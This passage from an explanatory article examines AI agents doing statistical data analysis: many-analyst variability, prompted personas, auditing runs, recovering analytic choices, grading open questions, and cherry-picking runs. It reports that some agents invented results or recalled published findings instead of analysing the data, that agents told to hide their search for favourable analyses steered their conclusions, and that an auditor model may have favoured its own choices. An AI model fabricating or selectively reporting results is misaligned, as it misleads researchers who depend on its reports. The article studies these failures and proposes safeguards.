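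Five data sets passed both tests. In another five, the average answer on the real data was "no". In the remaining one, the agent leaned towards "yes", with an average of 55.8, but the overlap was 0.28, above the cut-off of 0.2. This case is borderline because the researchers chose the cut-off themselves.

Shuffling can't show whether an agent has mistaken a misleading relationship for a real one, because it destroys both. Suppose a laboratory processed all the treated samples on one day and all the controls on another, and the difference in days changed the gene counts. An agent that ignored this would answer "yes" on the real data and "no" on the shuffled data, passing both tests even though its conclusion was wrong.

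### When competent analysts disagree

Runs can also differ because the agent made different defensible choices. Cui and Alexander had six models write code to analyse government appointments in a Canadian province, with ten attempts for each combination of model, instructions and temperature. The estimates fell into clusters, which the researchers trace to decisions made while preparing the data, such as how to order records with the same date and how to handle missing values. Most attempts found no significant trend, as a human analyst had, but a few could have led to the opposite conclusion.

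Human researchers have the same problem. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published a study in which 29 teams analysed the same data to find out whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. According to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, meaning almost three times the odds, according to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026).

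*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) has since confirmed on a much larger scale that this is common. For each of 100 published studies, at least five researchers reanalysed the data behind one claim. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a set tolerance.

### Thousands of AI analysts

Studies with human teams can take years to organise. Bertran and colleagues replaced the teams with agents, which let them repeat the analysis thousands of times and change one condition at a time. The agents analysed the soccer data, a trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American survey data on television news and political views. The researchers specified the estimand for each dataset so that the agents would not disagree because they were estimating different things.

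The analysts were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each model ran under five sets of instructions, which the researchers call personas. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as true. The other two told the agent to search for the analysis that most favoured the hypothesis, and the stronger of these also told it not to mention this in its report.

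Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited each of the study's 4,946 runs using the full trace, because in early trials some agents had invented their results or recalled the published soccer finding instead of analysing the data. It passed 3,303 runs (67%). It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the three milder personas, but 53% and 57% under the two that asked for favourable results.

The runs that passed still disagreed, and their estimates on the survey data ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the persona that pushed hardest for support than under the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the survey data and 66 on the programming data. Auditing narrowed this gap but did not close it. The choice of model also made a substantial difference on the soccer and programming data, even under the same persona.

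Explicitly instructing an agent to search for support for the hypothesis caused most of the steering. Telling it that the hypothesis was true or false had only a modest effect. The audit is a weak point in the study because the auditor was the same model as one of the analysts, and that analyst had the fewest runs rejected (18%). That analyst may have been the best of the four, or the auditor may have been more likely to accept choices it would also have made.

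Later studies conflict on whether a stated belief is enough to bias an agent. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave Claude Code agents opposing beliefs about immigration and asked them to analyse rigorously whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The average gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same kind of survey data with newer models and found that a stated belief had almost no effect on the estimates.

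The studies' different designs could explain their disagreement. Miao and colleagues had each agent fit 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then choose one to report. The two groups of agents had nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they searched, and their final choices widened the gap. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models in a run, which hides any bias in choosing among them.

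In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, an instruction to select supportive results greatly changed Claude Code's conclusions but barely changed its estimates. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 ordinary runs and in 18 of 20 runs with the instruction. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. A comparison of the estimates alone would have missed the change in Claude Code's conclusions.

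### Recovering the choices

To explain why analyses disagree, researchers have to know which choices each analyst made. They usually list the choices they expect and classify each analysis against that list. Bertran and colleagues used 21 categories, and their files for 207 of the soccer analyses contain 1,120 recovered choices. Balaji and colleagues point out that 33% of these choices fit none of the categories.

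ForkSCOPE builds its list from the analyses themselves. A language model reads each script and report and marks every passage where the analyst made a choice. It then groups choices that do the same thing, even if the analysts described them differently, and each group becomes an option. Finally, it collects competing options into a "fork". Two options compete if one competent analyst could not do both in the same script. Otherwise, they belong to different forks.

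Balaji and colleagues applied this to 204 of the AI analyses and 19 of the human ones. They found 3,946 choices, which they reduced to 777 options at 317 forks. Only 17 forks were both common and contested: at least a quarter of the analyses reached them, and the analysts split over what to do. The choice most strongly linked to the final verdict was how to calculate the standard errors, which determine whether a result counts as significant. That choice may not have caused the verdict, because analysts who made one choice also tended to make certain others.

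Repeating the grouping on identical input gave between 281 and 317 forks, so the exact number is uncertain. The common forks were much more stable. All 40 forks that more than ten analyses reached in one build reappeared in a second build.

Using only the text of the reports, the method could recover about 64% of the choices in the AI analysts' code and 53% of those in the human analysts' code.

### Grading when several answers are defensible

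When competent analysts disagree, scoring against one reference answer measures agreement with the analyst who wrote it. Suppose a benchmark takes its reference answer to the soccer question from one of the 29 teams. If that team found a significant effect, 19 of the other 28 teams (68%) pass. If it didn't, only 8 (29%) pass, even though the other teams' work is equally good in both cases.

Benchmark builders can avoid some of these disputes by rewriting ambiguous questions or by simulating data with only one defensible answer. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the written method of one human team, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's. Builders could similarly use many runs to check whether a question is specific enough to have a single answer. But, as with the rewritten BixBench questions, the benchmark would no longer test the choices specified in its instructions.

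Graders could also accept a range of answers, but this works only if sound analyses give similar results. On the soccer data, a grader that accepted anything from 0.89 to 2.93 would pass nearly any conclusion, including many from broken analyses.

Evaluators can also report the whole spread instead of choosing an answer. Miao and colleagues had agents produce 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that passed an AI review, at a cost of about $100. They then measured how unusual a reported result $t_0$ is among these analyses with what they call the m-value:

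$m = 2 \min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\}$

Here $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the collection. If 1.5% of the analyses gave a result at least as negative as the reported one, its m-value would be 0.03. An m-value compares a result with those from other analyses of the same data, rather than with those expected from the same analysis of new data, as a p-value does. In this case, the choice of analysis mattered more than sampling variation. The middle 95% of the agents' estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own 95% confidence interval.

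The spread helps readers decide how far to trust a result, but it is a poor basis for grading one. A small m-value means that few agents got such a result, which could happen because most of them made the same mistake. The spread also depends on which models and personas produced the analyses. Of the human teams' reported results, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from typical analyses. Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, which could also make their results look unusual.

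Grading the validity of the method comes closest to what evaluators want to know, and it allows for more than one right answer, but reviewers disagree. Miao and colleagues had three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field review each of 40 analyses. A majority of the reviewers found no major error in 31 of the analyses (78%), but agreement between pairs of reviewers was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers saw a summary of each analysis and not its code, so they couldn't have found programming errors.

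*BIABench* reports almost no correlation (−0.03) between an expert's process scores and the quality of the results in one set of runs. Five of those runs scored 0.74 to 0.82 for process but below 0.1 for results. An analysis can follow a sensible plan and still fail because of one wrong setting.

The most defensible way to grade open questions is therefore probably to check the code for specific errors that would invalidate any answer, such as ignoring a known batch effect. Reviewers should agree more easily on these errors than on whether an analysis is good overall. The checklist of errors will need regular additions, because many choices fell outside the 21 categories. The grade should appear with the spread of results from the runs that pass, so that readers can see how much the answer still depends on defensible choices.

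### Choosing the run with the preferred answer

Because runs are cheap, it is also easy to repeat them until an agent gives the desired answer, then report only that run. The chance of getting at least one such answer in k runs is pass@k with "supports my hypothesis" in place of "is correct". In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% of ordinary runs. At that rate, 22 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one supportive report. They would cost about $37 in total at the $1.68 or so per run that Miao and colleagues reported for their own agents.

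The user wouldn't have to give the agent any improper instructions, and the chosen run could pass a careful audit. Its trace would show whether the agent had tried several statistical models and kept the most favourable one, but not that the user had discarded 21 other runs.

Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their exact prompts along with the code and data, and to report results from many analyses instead of one. Published prompts would show whether the agent was told to look for support for the hypothesis, but not whether the user discarded unwelcome runs. To prevent that, researchers could commit in advance to a number of runs and a rule for turning the estimates into a verdict, and the platform running the agent could keep a log they can't edit. A fixed rule would also have made it harder for Claude Code to change its verdict without changing its estimates. When told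 to select supportive results, it gave no explicit rule in 12 of 20 plans, and at least 10 of those 12 runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.
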